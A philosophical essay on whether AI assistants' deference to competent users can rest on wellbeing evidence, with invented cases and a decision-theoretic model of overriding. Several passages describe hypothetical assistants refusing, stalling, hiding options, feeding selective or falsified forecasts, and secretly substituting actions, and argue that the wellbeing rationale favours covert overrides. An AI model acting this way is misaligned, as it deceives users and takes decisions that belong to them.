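# The contingency objection to grounding anti-paternalism in wellbeing evidence

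## Deferring to users because it is good for them

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A father who confiscates his adult son's cigarettes acts paternalistically, and so does a doctor who conceals a diagnosis to spare a patient distress. Philosophers have argued about such cases mainly in connection with law and medicine, but similar cases now arise with AI assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks such as sending messages or booking courses. People bring them decisions about work, health and money, and an assistant may predict that some of those decisions will turn out badly for the person making them.

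Deferring to a competent user means informing and advising them but leaving decisions about their own life to them. Overriding a decision means blocking or secretly redirecting it for the user's own good. People whose capacity is impaired, such as someone delirious with fever, do not count as competent here. One defence of deference is that people do better when others support their choices, so an assistant built to benefit its users should leave their choices to them.

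### Overriding and advising

Philosophers disagree about how to define paternalism, but in the survey *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) finds that definitions typically share three conditions: the act interferes with someone, that person has not consented, and the motive is the person's own good. Some writers add that the paternalist must feel superior to the person. Grill treats attitudes as secondary, so the concept can be applied to software without settling whether a program can feel superior to anyone.

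The condition about consent matters a good deal in practice. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore what he said once the Sirens began to sing, and most philosophers do not count their obedience as ordinary paternalism. A user who asks an assistant to block gambling sites after midnight is in a similar position. Grill considers it an open and difficult question how long such an instruction binds the person's later self.

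Whether an act is paternalistic also depends on its motive. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud to protect the victim is not being paternalistic towards the fraudster. Many cases are mixed, such as a law against drunk driving, which protects both the driver and everyone else on the road. Some philosophers therefore apply the word "paternalistic" to reasons instead of actions, and ask whether a person's own good should count as a reason for interfering with them. This version suits assistants well, because a single refusal can have several reasons.

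An invented case helps to show what interference by an assistant looks like. Ines is a forty-year-old bookkeeper with a year's savings and no dependants. She asks her assistant to write a letter of resignation and send it on Friday, because she wants to retrain as a furniture maker. The assistant predicts that she will be lonelier and less happy in the workshop than in the office. It could override her in at least five ways:

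- It refuses to write the letter, on the ground that resigning would be bad for her.
- It delays, holding the letter back until Monday in the hope that she loses her nerve.
- It hides an option, leaving the one course with a free place off the list she asked for.
- It steers her with selective information, reporting how many small workshops close and omitting how many furniture makers like their work.
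- It silently does something else, sending her employer a request for unpaid leave and telling her that the matter is in hand.

Grill separates restricting a person's options from substituting one's own judgment for theirs, and the five cases include both. Refusal is the mildest because Ines knows it has happened and can write the letter herself, though it can still burden her if the assistant manages her correspondence. Hiding, steering and silent substitution all depend on her not knowing about them.

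Deference rules out all of this, but the assistant can still tell Ines that it thinks she is making a mistake, and why. It can ask whether she has considered a leave of absence, or point out that she has often described her colleagues as her main company. Grill notes that Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wrote the classic attack on paternalism, accepted reasoned argument as a way to influence people for their good without interfering. If Ines still wants the letter sent after hearing this, a deferential assistant sends it.

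The boundary between informing and steering is less clear than the examples suggest, because every answer involves choosing what to include and how to order it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, which means deliberately designing choices so that people choose better while keeping every option open. Grill observes that people often have no preference independent of how the options are presented, so some design is unavoidable, and concludes that truly non-interfering design is not paternalism in the normal sense. An assistant, for example, has to list one option first. Selection becomes an override when the assistant arranges the material to produce the decision it prefers and relies on the user not noticing. Some cases remain hard, since an honest summary that opens with the gravest risk will also sway some people.

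### What self-determination theory claims

The psychological case for deference rests largely on self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. It holds that satisfying three basic needs promotes wellbeing. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) defines autonomy as experiencing one's behaviour as self-endorsed and volitional, competence as feeling effective in one's environment, and relatedness as feeling care and connection with others.

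In an early example of this research, Deci had college students work on abstract puzzles in three sessions on separate days, with popular magazines within reach. Some were paid for solving puzzles in the middle session. In the last session, when nobody was paid, those students spent less time on the puzzles than the others did. Deci measured intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a thing for its own sake, by the time students freely spent on the puzzles. By that measure, payment had weakened it.

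Autonomy in this theory is compatible with depending on others. A patient can autonomously hand a decision to a trusted doctor, as long as she endorses the arrangement. In *Self-realisation and usefulness*, a critique of the theory, the economist Sugden (2023) argues that the theory is about people's perceptions of self-determination and leaves open whether they actually control anything. This focus on perceptions makes the theory testable with questionnaires, but it also means that the data record how supported people feel, which only partly reflects how others treat them.

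In the theory, autonomy support means offering people choices, giving them reasons and acknowledging their view instead of pressing them. An autonomy-supportive teacher lets pupils decide how to go about a task, explains what the task is for, accepts that some find it dull, and avoids words like "must" and "should". A controlling teacher issues commands, uses prizes and punishments to get compliance, scolds, or shows approval only to pupils who perform. Researchers usually measure the difference by asking teachers or pupils about it. In one early study, Deci and colleagues had teachers rate their own style and then assessed the pupils. Those with autonomy-supportive teachers showed more intrinsic motivation and thought themselves more capable. In most later work, the pupils rate both the teacher and their own wellbeing.

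Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024), in *Need Support and Need Thwarting*, pooled 637 samples totalling 388,912 students. Across 47 of those samples, with 22,000 students, they found a correlation of .38 between autonomy support and general wellbeing (95% confidence interval .34 to .42). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and by the benchmarks they use, .30 is already relatively large. A correlation of .38 means that variation in perceived support is associated with about 14% of the variation in wellbeing between students. Autonomy thwarting, or controlling treatment, had a correlation of −.34 with emotional wellbeing across nine samples.

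In that database, 73% of the studies measured everything at one time and only 5% were experiments, so Howard and colleagues draw no causal conclusions. For example, happy pupils may rate their teachers more kindly. Slemp and colleagues also report a strong positive relation between support and wellbeing, using 881 samples from schools, workplaces, sport, health care and families. The two reviews are not independent, because they share an author and part of a literature search, but the wider one shows that the pattern extends beyond schools.

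A defender of deference needs evidence that supporting people's choices changes their lives. The relevant measure is the average effect, the mean difference a treatment makes across the people studied, which intervention studies estimate. According to *Using self‐determination theory in research and evaluation in primary care*, a review of the theory's use in medicine, Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled over 70 intervention studies on health behaviour and found mostly positive changes, of modest and uneven size.

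Effects can vary widely around an average of this kind. In Howard and colleagues' result, 80% of the true correlations lie between .19 and .57 depending on the sample, so the link is about three times as strong in some student groups as in others. Elsewhere in psychology, the range can include negative effects. *Toward Personalized Psychoeducational Interventions for Psychophysical Health*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of teaching-based psychological programmes, found a mean benefit of 0.66 standard deviations, but its prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.46 to 1.78. Those programmes are not specifically about autonomy support, and I cite them only to show how much results can vary around a clearly positive average. Both intervals describe differences between groups, and individuals within each group differ as well.

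### The wellbeing ground

From this material a defender of deference can build a short argument. The wellbeing ground is the claim that deference is justified because, and only because, it makes people's lives go better. Set out in steps, and limited to decisions that mainly concern the person who makes them, it runs:

1. Others should treat a person in whatever way makes that person's life go better.
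2. Supporting people's own choices makes their lives go better.
3. So an assistant should defer to its users.

The first step is a fairly modest moral claim, though the words "and only because" mean that there would be no reason left to defer to users if deference stopped helping them. The claim about supporting choices is empirical and draws on self-determination theory.

This evidence supports deference only indirectly. Deference permits much of what the psychologists call support, such as offering options, giving reasons and taking the person's feelings seriously. But an assistant that sends Ines's letter without a word defers to her while giving her hardly any support. Howard and colleagues also point out that an autonomy-supportive teacher will not necessarily give in to every demand of a child, so a teacher can score well on these scales and still sometimes say no. The studies compare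 generally supportive treatment with less supportive treatment, so they do not isolate the effect of overriding one decision.

Secret overrides raise a further difficulty. If the theory concerns perceived self-determination, as Sugden argues, then an override that Ines never discovers does not affect her sense of choice, and her questionnaire answers would not change. A defender can reply that people do find out, and that users would stop trusting an assistant known to do such things. That is plausible, but it is a different empirical claim from the one the pooled studies support. Howard and colleagues' data also concern support from teachers and parents, so applying the result to software assumes that people respond to a program's pressure or respect roughly as they respond to a person's.

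### From psychology to law

Arvanitis and Kalliris (2017), in *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship*, had already made a similar argument about governments. They start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. They accept this ideal, which they call self-authorship, and count it as a significant component of wellbeing. But they think philosophers lack an account of when people actually live this way, and they take one from self-determination theory. On this account, people author their lives to the extent that they act from interest or from values they have made their own, and they do this best when their surroundings support their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness.

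A state that cares about self-authorship should therefore judge its laws by their effect on people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Any policy that undermines these needs is on the face of it a bad idea and requires special justification. Arvanitis and Kalliris add that an intervention must not be self-defeating, leaving people with less autonomy or wellbeing than before, and that it must not consistently favour particular social groups.

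Arvanitis and Kalliris think paternalism damages self-authorship, whereas critics usually complain that it restricts freedom. On their view, removing the coercion does not remove the problem. Manipulative messages, rewards and policies that exploit people's biases can threaten autonomy just as much, even when every option stays open. So leaving Ines free to resign does not excuse an assistant that feeds her selected statistics.

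But the same test permits some paternalism. A mild intervention can be compatible with self-authorship if it affects only the option it targets and promotes behaviour that the person endorses or very probably would endorse, especially if it also teaches something that makes later interventions less likely. Arvanitis and Kalliris use this to explain why people rarely protest against laws that protect them from injury but resent interference with religion, politics or personal life. The explanation fits common experience, though they offer no new data for it. In *Self-Authorship, Well-being and Paternalism* (2017), Kalliris goes further, arguing that some aspects of a good life need no endorsement, so the state may promote them by means that restrict autonomy.

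So neither paper supports a ban on overriding people. In the joint paper, Arvanitis and Kalliris grant that governments have legitimate concerns besides autonomy and wellbeing. They call the theory "still a work in progress" and say that using it in law will need more evidence and more theory. They are writing about states, whose legislatures have to guess what a whole population would endorse, while an assistant that has read years of Ines's messages would be guessing about one person.

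### Why people find it attractive

Someone who defends deference to users only because it makes their lives go better does not need a theory of rights, and can talk to people who reject such theories. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended personal sovereignty, the view that a competent person has the right to decide about their own life whether or not they decide well. He compared the person to a state whose waters even a small foreign fishing boat may not enter without permission. Anyone who takes this view has to say how far the right extends. Grill calls the limits of a person's area of legitimate control largely an unsolved puzzle, since almost everything people do affects somebody else. Arvanitis and Kalliris object that a homeless beggar can hold every sovereignty right and still have no real control over her life.

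The other attraction of deferring to users because it is good for them is that this reason can be tested. People who disagree about the nature of persons can still agree on a questionnaire or a trial. Arvanitis and Kalliris recommend this approach for public disputes. They want the state to look at effects on need support instead of waiting for a consensus on values that will never come. A company that makes an assistant could do the same on a small scale by giving one group of users a version that defers and another a version that interferes, then asking both groups some months later how they are doing. But anyone who proposes such a trial accepts that the interfering version might turn out to be better for users. This leads to the contingency objection, which holds that a reason for deference that lasts only as long as the results are favourable protects people too weakly or for the wrong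 reason.

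## The objection that this reason could fail

Ruth is 58 and runs a hospital appointments desk. She asks her AI assistant to help her cash in her pension and open a fabric shop. She is competent, her pension scheme allows the withdrawal, and nobody else depends on the money. The assistant tells her it expects the shop to fail and shows her the figures. She reads them, asks sensible questions about rent, and says she wants to go ahead.

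The assistant predicts that Ruth will be worse off if it helps her than if it stops her, even after accounting for money, the pleasure she would take in running the shop, and her anger at being stopped. Its forecasts of this kind are well calibrated, so when it is 90% confident, about nine in ten come true. Ruth could be an exception, but the assistant has good reason to think she is not.

Ruth has put the assistant in charge of her paperwork, so it could stop her openly by refusing to file the forms and telling her so. It could also stop her covertly, by giving her a second forecast that is gloomier than the one it believes and leaving the cheaper premises out of her search results. Ruth then drops the plan, thinks she changed her own mind, and never learns otherwise. Her sense of choosing is intact, so she feels no anger that would offset the gain.

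The example deliberately assumes that the assistant knows a great deal about Ruth, because the contingency objection concerns what the wellbeing ground implies when deferring to someone would be worse for them. Whether any system could know this much about her is a separate question.

### The argument step by step

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deference has only one justification, which is that it makes people's lives go better.
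2. The fact behind this justification is an average, taken over many people and many decisions.
3. A system may know that a particular case departs from the average, and that this person will do better if the system overrides her.
4. So in that case the wellbeing ground itself tells the system to override her.

A doctor who prescribes penicillin because it helps people with infections has, for the same reason, grounds to withhold it from a patient she knows is allergic. The average benefit is only her best guess for a patient she knows nothing more specific about. The same reasoning applies to deference if its justification is wellbeing. Deference can harm a particular person even if it benefits people on average, and the assistant has evidence that it would harm Ruth.

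The word "know" is stronger than the argument needs. Someone who cares about results has to act on what they expect, so the argument works if overriding Ruth has the better expected outcome, even though the forecast might be wrong.

The conclusion is that the assistant has lost its reason to defer and gained a reason to override. The first claim follows from the premise that deference has no justification other than wellbeing. The second also requires the moral claim that others should treat a person in whatever way makes her life go better. A defender could give up that moral claim and say that Ruth's good is a reason to defer to her but never a reason to interfere. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, describes a doctrine of this kind, on which certain facts cannot count as reasons when they otherwise would. But someone who adopts such a filter has a principle against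 paternalism that does not come from evidence about wellbeing. And if they also keep the premise that wellbeing is the only justification for deference, the assistant has no reason either to help Ruth or to stop her.

The open and the secret override both keep Ruth out of the shop, but only the open one makes her angry. The wellbeing ground therefore implies that the secret override is better, though many people would consider it worse. The usual reply is that people find out about secret overrides, but Ruth never does.

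Gerald Dworkin made the central point about John Stuart Mill in section V of *Paternalism* (1972). Mill allowed exceptions to the rules against lying and breaking faith, yet held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason for compulsion. Mill was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much good they produce overall, so to justify "never" he would have to show that compelling people for their own good always does more harm than it prevents. Dworkin thinks this is false, because stopping a man from selling himself into slavery, taking heroin or driving without a seat belt may well be the lesser evil. The utilitarian argument therefore yields only a presumption against interference, and in his view a fairly weak one.

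A presumption holds until someone produces enough evidence against it. Dworkin proposes that lawmakers carry a heavy burden of proof, under which they must show exactly what harm they are preventing and how probable it is. They must also choose the least restrictive means, even at great expense. Few legislatures could meet this standard for any one citizen. The assistant comes much closer, since it has a calibrated forecast of harm to Ruth in particular and has already tried advice.

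### What each reply has to deny

Anyone who wants the assistant to help Ruth has to reject something in the argument. The most direct option is to deny that a system could ever know such a thing about her, and much of Mill's case for leaving people to choose works this way. The other options correspond closely to a list in Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986, pages 57 to 62) of four ways a person's right to decide can relate to that person's good. One has a strict and a looser form, so the table has five rows. The application to Ruth is new.

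| How the right to decide relates to the person's good | What this denies in the objection | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | That a case like Ruth's can exist | Helps her, and treats its forecast as mistaken |
| They coincide so nearly always that policy should presume it | That the assistant should judge case by case | Helps her, even if its forecast is right |
| They usually coincide, and the good prevails when they conflict | Nothing | Stops her |
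| They usually coincide, and the right prevails when they conflict | That wellbeing is the only justification | Helps her |
| They usually coincide, and one weighs them when they conflict | That wellbeing is the only justification | Depends on the weights |

If people's right to decide for themselves is grounded in their wellbeing, Feinberg says, it is wholly derivative and has no force where it conflicts with the good it serves. He says people overlook this because a strong enough instrumental case for letting people decide will differ from a basic right only in rare instances. He thinks Mill's case was so strong that Mill fooled himself and his critics into thinking he opposed paternalism without exception. Feinberg's evidence is Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery, which he reads as an admission that the right and the good sometimes conflict.

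A utilitarian can reject every paternalistic act only if respecting a person's right to choose always serves that person's good. Feinberg grants that forcing an outsider's judgment on someone always does that person some harm. But Mill did not and could not show that this harm always exceeds the harm prevented. Ruth's anger is a harm of this kind, and the forecast already includes it. A policy of presuming that people's choices serve their good is more plausible, though Feinberg suspects that it raises problems of justice when the presumption is false. He himself gives priority to the right to choose, which he calls sovereign, for reasons that do not depend on outcomes.

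Replacing wellbeing with autonomy as the value to be promoted does not avoid the problem. Coons and Weber, in the *Introduction* to their collection *Paternalism: Theory and Practice*, point out that restricting someone's freedom now can give them more freedom overall, as when someone is prevented from signing a slavery contract. In a milder case, an assistant that aims to maximise Ruth's autonomy over her lifetime might stop her from cashing in her pension, because a woman of 70 with no savings has fewer choices than one with a modest income. Coons and Weber think the problem arises for every value that one tries to promote, even the absence of paternalism. The least paternalistic country in the world might protect its citizens from worse paternalism elsewhere by forbidding them to emigrate.

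The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a reply to Feinberg, Arneson (2005) argues that any right can give way when upholding it would have very bad consequences and infringing it would barely affect the interest it protects. He gives the example of a man falling from a tall building who will die in seconds. Shooting him on the way down would still infringe his right not to be killed, but it would take almost nothing from him. Arneson applies the same reasoning to autonomy, arguing that a seat-belt law interferes with people's control over their lives far less than a theocracy that regulates nearly every choice.

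This argument is serious, but it is weaker in Ruth's case than it may seem, because opening a shop at 58 would shape the rest of her working life. Dworkin similarly contrasts requiring seat belts, which does not spoil the drive, with banning mountain climbing, which can take away something central to who a person is. Keeping Ruth from opening her shop is closer to the climbing ban. So someone who weighs the right against the good, and who accepts Arneson's point about trivial interferences, could still think that the assistant should file the forms unless the predicted harm is very large.

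### Practical, modal and explanatory versions

Ruth's case may trouble people for different reasons. The practical version of the objection is that such cases will occur, and that systems relying on the wellbeing ground will override people in those cases. The modal version is that such cases could occur, and that deference should not depend on their absence. The explanatory version is that even where deference is right, the wellbeing ground is the wrong reason for it.

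The practical version is a prediction, so facts could refute it. Coons and Weber give the usual reasons for optimism, which are that officials do not know the people they govern and that a law applies to everyone, so it cannot adjust to individual interests. They add that a wise friend may judge a depressed person's interests better than that person does, and an assistant may be more like the friend than the official. Even rare exceptions could also be numerous. If one decision in ten thousand were like Ruth's, an assistant that handled ten million decisions would meet a thousand of them.

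If someone proved that no system will ever reliably identify such a case, the practical version of the objection would fail. The modal version would still stand, because it does not depend on a prediction.

An example shows why someone might care about cases that never arise. Imagine that Ruth has a brother whose plans always turn out well, and that two assistants would each help him with every plan for the rest of his life. The first, which is the kind the wellbeing ground produces, would block him as soon as a forecast went against him. The second would not. No forecast ever does go against him, so the assistants behave identically, but with the first his freedom always depends on what the next forecast happens to be.

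Rawls (1999) raises a similar objection to utilitarian defences of liberty in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Critics often said that utilitarianism would allow slavery if slavery produced more happiness, and utilitarians replied that it normally would not. In section 26 (pages 137 to 139 of the revised edition), Rawls argues that this reply is not enough. He imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thinks they would prefer to secure their liberties directly rather than let them depend on "uncertain and speculative actuarial calculations".

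Part of this is caution, since the calculations may be wrong, and better evidence would answer that worry. But Rawls adds a reason, close to the modal version, that holds even if the calculations always favour liberty. People gain something by declaring to one another, once and for all, that they "do not wish that things had been different".

The parallel with Ruth is imperfect. Rawls worries mainly about societies that sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, whereas an assistant that blocks Ruth's shop affects only her interests. But in both cases, a protection depends on a calculation.

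Rawls limits this point in the same pages. He denies that moral principles must hold in all possible worlds, and says they may properly rest on general facts about economics and psychology, provided that these are true and sufficiently general. So defenders of the modal version must explain what is wrong with relying on the particular fact behind the wellbeing ground, not just object that the ground relies on facts.

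One answer is that the wellbeing ground depends on nobody being able to identify the cases where overriding people's choices would be better for them. Whether anyone can do this depends partly on the state of forecasting, so an improved model could change it from one month to the next, even if people and their needs stayed the same. A principle based on human psychology is exposed to much slower changes.

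Arneson raises another problem for the modal version. He argues that an absolute right must hold even in far-fetched examples, as long as they are possible. Someone who uses merely possible cases against the wellbeing ground must therefore let Arneson use them against an absolute right to decide, and one can always imagine a harm so great and an interference so slight that upholding the right looks fanatical. This is a good reason not to conclude from the modal version that deference must be absolute. It does not defeat the more modest conclusion that an assistant's deference should not depend on the latest forecast.

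The explanatory version of the objection applies even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the forecast for the fabric shop had been excellent. The assistant files the forms, as Ruth asked. On the wellbeing ground, her decision counts only because the assistant judged that her plan would do her good. She might reasonably say that she didn't need its approval to spend her own pension.

Coons and Weber give the best argument I know of for this version. Most people who dislike paternalism have never seen the sociological and economic data that a utilitarian case against it would need. They also do not regret that paternalistic policies fail, and would not wish for a breakthrough in social engineering that made such policies succeed. So even a complete empirical case looks like a rationalisation of a conviction held for other reasons. Rawls similarly observes in section 33 (page 185) that people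 have more confidence in equal liberty than in the premises from which a utilitarian would derive it.

This is evidence about what people think, and people can be right to follow a rule without knowing what makes it a good one. Cooks threw away spoiled meat long before anyone had heard of bacteria. The point about the breakthrough is harder to explain away. A cook who learned about bacteria would welcome a treatment that made the meat safe, but most opponents of paternalism would not welcome paternalism that made people better off. A defender of the wellbeing ground can reply that they should, but that reply revises the ordinary objection to paternalism instead of explaining it.

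Some philosophers make the stronger claim that paternalism is distinctively wrong because it takes the person's wellbeing as a reason for acting. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, starts from this belief in order to criticise attempts to build on it. The explanatory version does not need this claim. It can accept that Ruth's good is a reason for the assistant to warn her about the rent, and deny only that her good is what makes it right to file the forms.

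A deference policy is a standing rule that the assistant does not override competent users, even when it judges that it should. A company that adopts this rule because it produces the best results overall can answer the practical version of the objection, since the assistant will help Ruth despite its forecast. But the modal version remains, because the company would have to drop the rule if a more selective one began to produce better results. The company's reason for helping Ruth is also still that helping people generally does them good.

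A reply can also succeed against the explanatory version and fail against the others. Someone might argue that caring about Ruth's happiness is the right reason to support her, because that is how a good friend would think. That may be true, but a friend who thinks only in this way would also hide the cheaper premises from her if he were sure enough that this would make her happier. Putting a person's right to decide ahead of her good answers all three versions, but anyone who takes this view must then deal with Arneson's examples.

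### Weak evidence and abuse

The contingency objection is easy to confuse with the complaint that the evidence for the wellbeing ground is weak, but it applies even if the evidence is good. That complaint is fair, since the studies are mostly correlational and do not test single overrides, but better studies could answer it. Better evidence about individuals would strengthen the contingency objection by making it easier to find people like Ruth. A perfect trial showing that autonomy support helps 95% of people would confirm the average benefit but leave open what to do about the other 5%.

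The other complaint is that companies will abuse a licence to override people's choices. An assistant might steer Ruth away from her shop because the assistant's maker earns a fee if she leaves her pension where it is, or wants to avoid a lawsuit. The company could easily but falsely claim that either override was for her own good. This is probably the more pressing danger in practice, and outside audits or a ban on commissions might reduce it. But in the example, the assistant is honest about its aims, and its only aim is for Ruth to do well.

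Grill distinguishes four types of objection to paternalism and argues that only the principled one amounts to a distinct moral doctrine. Someone can object on grounds of evidence or abuse and still think paternalism would be fine if it worked and honest people were in charge. The danger of abuse matters to what rule a company should adopt, since users cannot tell whether the company overrode their choice out of concern for them or to meet a sales target. Someone who defends a deference policy by its results can count protection against such abuse as one of its benefits.

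## When a better prediction would justify overriding someone

The contingency objection depends on cases in which a person would do better if the assistant overrode her. Grounding anti-paternalism in evidence about wellbeing implies a rule for identifying those cases. The rule determines what must be predicted, and how good the prediction must be, to justify an override.

### The decision rule

Let D be a person's wellbeing if the assistant overrides her, minus her wellbeing if it defers to her. If D is above zero, the override leaves her better off. Deferring includes informing and advising, so D excludes any benefit that honest advice would have brought about anyway. Harm from the override itself also counts, so the anger Ruth would feel on finding her pension forms unfiled lowers her D.

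The assistant cannot know D exactly, so it has to use the expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by how probable they are. The rule is then:

*Override a person if the expected value of D, given everything the assistant knows, is above zero. Otherwise defer.*

Dworkin, who wants lawmakers to carry a heavy burden of proof, would set the threshold higher. Concern for wellbeing gives no reason to raise the threshold in a single case, because D already includes the harm of interfering with the person. Allowing an assistant to override people may also bring harms that fall on everyone, and these could justify a higher threshold, but that is an argument about general rules.

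The threshold applies to expected wellbeing, so the assistant's confidence that an override would help matters only through its effect on that expectation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that blocking the fabric shop leaves Ruth half a point better off on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, and a 10% chance that it leaves her five points worse off because the shop would have greatly improved her life. The expected value of D is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5, or −0.05, so the assistant should file the forms even though it is 90% sure that she would be better off without the shop. Conversely, if an override has a one in five chance of saving someone from an eight-point loss, and otherwise leaves them one point worse off, the expected value is 0.8, so the assistant should override even though the person will probably be worse off for it.

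### Average, conditional and individual effects

Statisticians have long studied this kind of decision, mostly for medical treatments. They call the difference a treatment makes to one person the individual effect. The conditional average effect is the mean effect among people who share certain known characteristics, such as age or medical history. If the treatment is an override, D is an individual effect, while the quantity in the decision rule is a conditional average over everyone the assistant can't distinguish from Ruth.

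*Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (Manski 2013) shows that the best way to use such information is to group people by their known characteristics and give each group the treatment with the best mean outcome in that group. It also proves that learning more about people cannot lower the average result if one knows how each group responds to each treatment. Extra facts are useful if they change the decision, and one can ignore them otherwise. This is the contingency objection in mathematical form. If an assistant knows how people respond, each new fact about Ruth will either improve its expected results or leave them unchanged, and the improvement may come from overriding her.

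The proviso is hard to meet. Manski gives the example of a doctor who knows a lot about each patient but has read only the overall results of a trial. He also illustrates the problem with the Perry Preschool Project, which from 1962 gave intensive educational and social services to a random sample of poor black children in Ypsilanti, Michigan. By age 19, 67% of the children had graduated from high school, against 49% of a second sample that did not receive the services. A social worker might be able to divide such children into two equal groups even though the experiment did not report results for each group. If she gives the programme to only one group, the overall graduation rate could be anywhere between 17% and 99% under Manski's formulas. Giving it to every child would produce a rate of 67%.

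An assistant is in much the same position as the social worker. It may have years of Ruth's messages, but the research on autonomy support reports averages over large samples, mostly of students. Nobody has measured how people with Ruth's history respond when a program holds back their pension forms. If the assistant guesses, its detailed knowledge of her may lead it to a worse choice than it would have made knowing less.

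Individual effects are harder still to learn, because nobody ever sees the same person both overridden and not overridden. Suppose that in the trial described earlier, 70% of users given the assistant that defers are doing well a year later, compared with 60% of those given the assistant that interferes. Interference might benefit nobody and harm 10% of users, or it might benefit 30% and harm 40%. Both possibilities fit the results exactly, and a larger trial would not distinguish them. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that one can calculate the exact share of people harmed only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same characteristics would have the same outcome under one of the treatments. Otherwise the data give only a range, which narrows as one learns more about the people in the trial.

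This matters for the premise that a system may know that a particular person will do better if it overrides her. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that even a conditional average can conceal people whom the treatment harms. An assistant can therefore have good evidence that overriding benefits people like Ruth on average, without good evidence that it would benefit Ruth. The decision rule requires only evidence of the average benefit, which a large enough trial could supply.

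### An invented example

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose D is normally distributed across users, with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same ten-point scale. An override makes the average user 0.3 points worse off, so an assistant with no information about individual users should always defer. But 27% of users have a D above zero and would gain from an override.

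Now give the assistant a predictor whose correlation with D is r. If r is 0, it assigns everyone the average of −0.3. If r is 1, it gives each person's true D. In between, if the predictor is also normally distributed, the assistant's best estimates spread around −0.3 with a standard deviation of s = 0.5r. The assistant overrides the people whose estimate is above zero. Averaged over all users, including those it leaves alone, the gain compared with always deferring is

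gain = s × φ(0.3/s) − 0.3 × Q(0.3/s),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x and Q(x) is the share of the area under the curve that lies above x. Q(0.3/s) is also the share of users whom the assistant overrides. With r = 0.6, s is 0.3 and 0.3/s is 1. The height of the curve there is 0.242 and the area above it is 0.159, so the gain is 0.3 × 0.242 − 0.3 × 0.159, or about 0.025 points.

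| Correlation r | Share of users the assistant overrides | Gain per user over always deferring | Share of those users who end up worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 0.0013 | about 45% |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 0.025 | about 36% |
| 0.9 | 25.2% | 0.068 | about 19% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 0.084 | 0% |

The value of prediction grows slowly at first. A correlation of 0.3 captures less than 2% of the gain that a perfect predictor would deliver, and a correlation of 0.6 captures about 30%. A formula in Manski and Sheshinski's *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2023) helps to explain this. The value of better information is the share of people whose treatment changes, multiplied by their average gain. Both factors are small for a weak predictor. With a correlation of 0.3, the assistant overrides very few people, and they gain only about 0.06 points each.

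Even so, the gain is positive at every correlation above zero, so the wellbeing ground permits some overriding however weak the correlation is. A less accurate predictor overrides fewer people. At a correlation of 0.6, more than a third of the users whom the assistant overrides would have done better if it had deferred. The rule permits this because the others gain more in total.

These results also depend on how much an override lowers the average user's wellbeing. If the average loss were only 0.1 points, the predictor with a correlation of 0.6 would produce a gain of 0.076, about three times the earlier figure. If the loss were 0.6 points, the gain would fall to 0.0025 and the assistant would override only 2.3% of users. The average loss for AI assistants is unknown, since users may resent a program's interference less than a teacher's, or much more. So two assistants with equally good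 predictors could be right to override users at quite different rates.

### Predicting a life and predicting the effect of an override

The correlation in the table is between the assistant's prediction and D, the difference between two outcomes, only one of which will happen. Most of the predictions that people would call accurate are about a single outcome, such as whether a business will survive its first year or how satisfied a person will be with her life in three years.

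Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that two users will be miserable next year. One is about to lose his wife to cancer, and nothing the assistant blocks or hides will change that. The other is about to take a job he will hate. The predictions are equally good, but only the second user could gain from an override. An assistant could even predict perfectly how everyone's life will go if it defers, and its predictions could still be uncorrelated with D. So we can't get a value of r from evidence that AI systems forecast people's lives accurately, however strong that evidence is.

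Manski and Sheshinski notice a similar gap in medicine. Many commentators conclude that doctors should follow guidelines because psychologists have repeatedly found that statistical formulas predict illness better than doctors do. Manski and Sheshinski reply that these studies compare predictions of risk. The right treatment also depends on what each patient would gain or lose from the options, and the studies did not test who judges that better.

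They also point out that greater accuracy often makes no difference. Some American guidelines recommend closer monitoring for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is 1.7% or more. A doctor who puts the risk at 4% when it is really 8% recommends the same care as one who gets it right. An error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Likewise, if D is −2 for a user who wants to marry her boyfriend, an assistant that estimates it at −0.5 is badly wrong but still does the right thing.

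The example of Ruth assumed that the assistant's forecasts are well calibrated. People can check this for rain forecasts by waiting to see how often it rains. But the forecast about Ruth is that she will be worse off if the assistant helps her than if it stops her, and no one can check that for a single person. The assistant could check such forecasts only for groups, by overriding a random half of the users for whom it predicts a positive D and later comparing the two halves. That would mean overriding people to learn whether it should, and in the invented example a substantial share of them would be worse off as a result.

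Without such a trial, the company has to learn from whatever overrides have already happened. Kallus states that this requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received which treatment is unrelated to how each would have fared under either. That would be hard to defend here. If the assistant overrode people because it detected panic in their messages, and the company recorded only their age and income, the people it overrode would be more panicked than others of the same age and income, and their panic could also affect how they fared.

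### Errors in measuring wellbeing

The rule also needs a scale on which to compare the two outcomes. Multiplying every score by ten would not change any decision, since D would keep its sign. The damaging errors are those that affect one outcome more than the other. Suppose the company measures wellbeing with a questionnaire that covers mood and money but not whether people feel that their life is their own, and so misses 0.2 points of the harm an override does. Every estimate of D is then 0.2 points too high, and the assistant starts overriding people whose true expected D is as low as −0.2.

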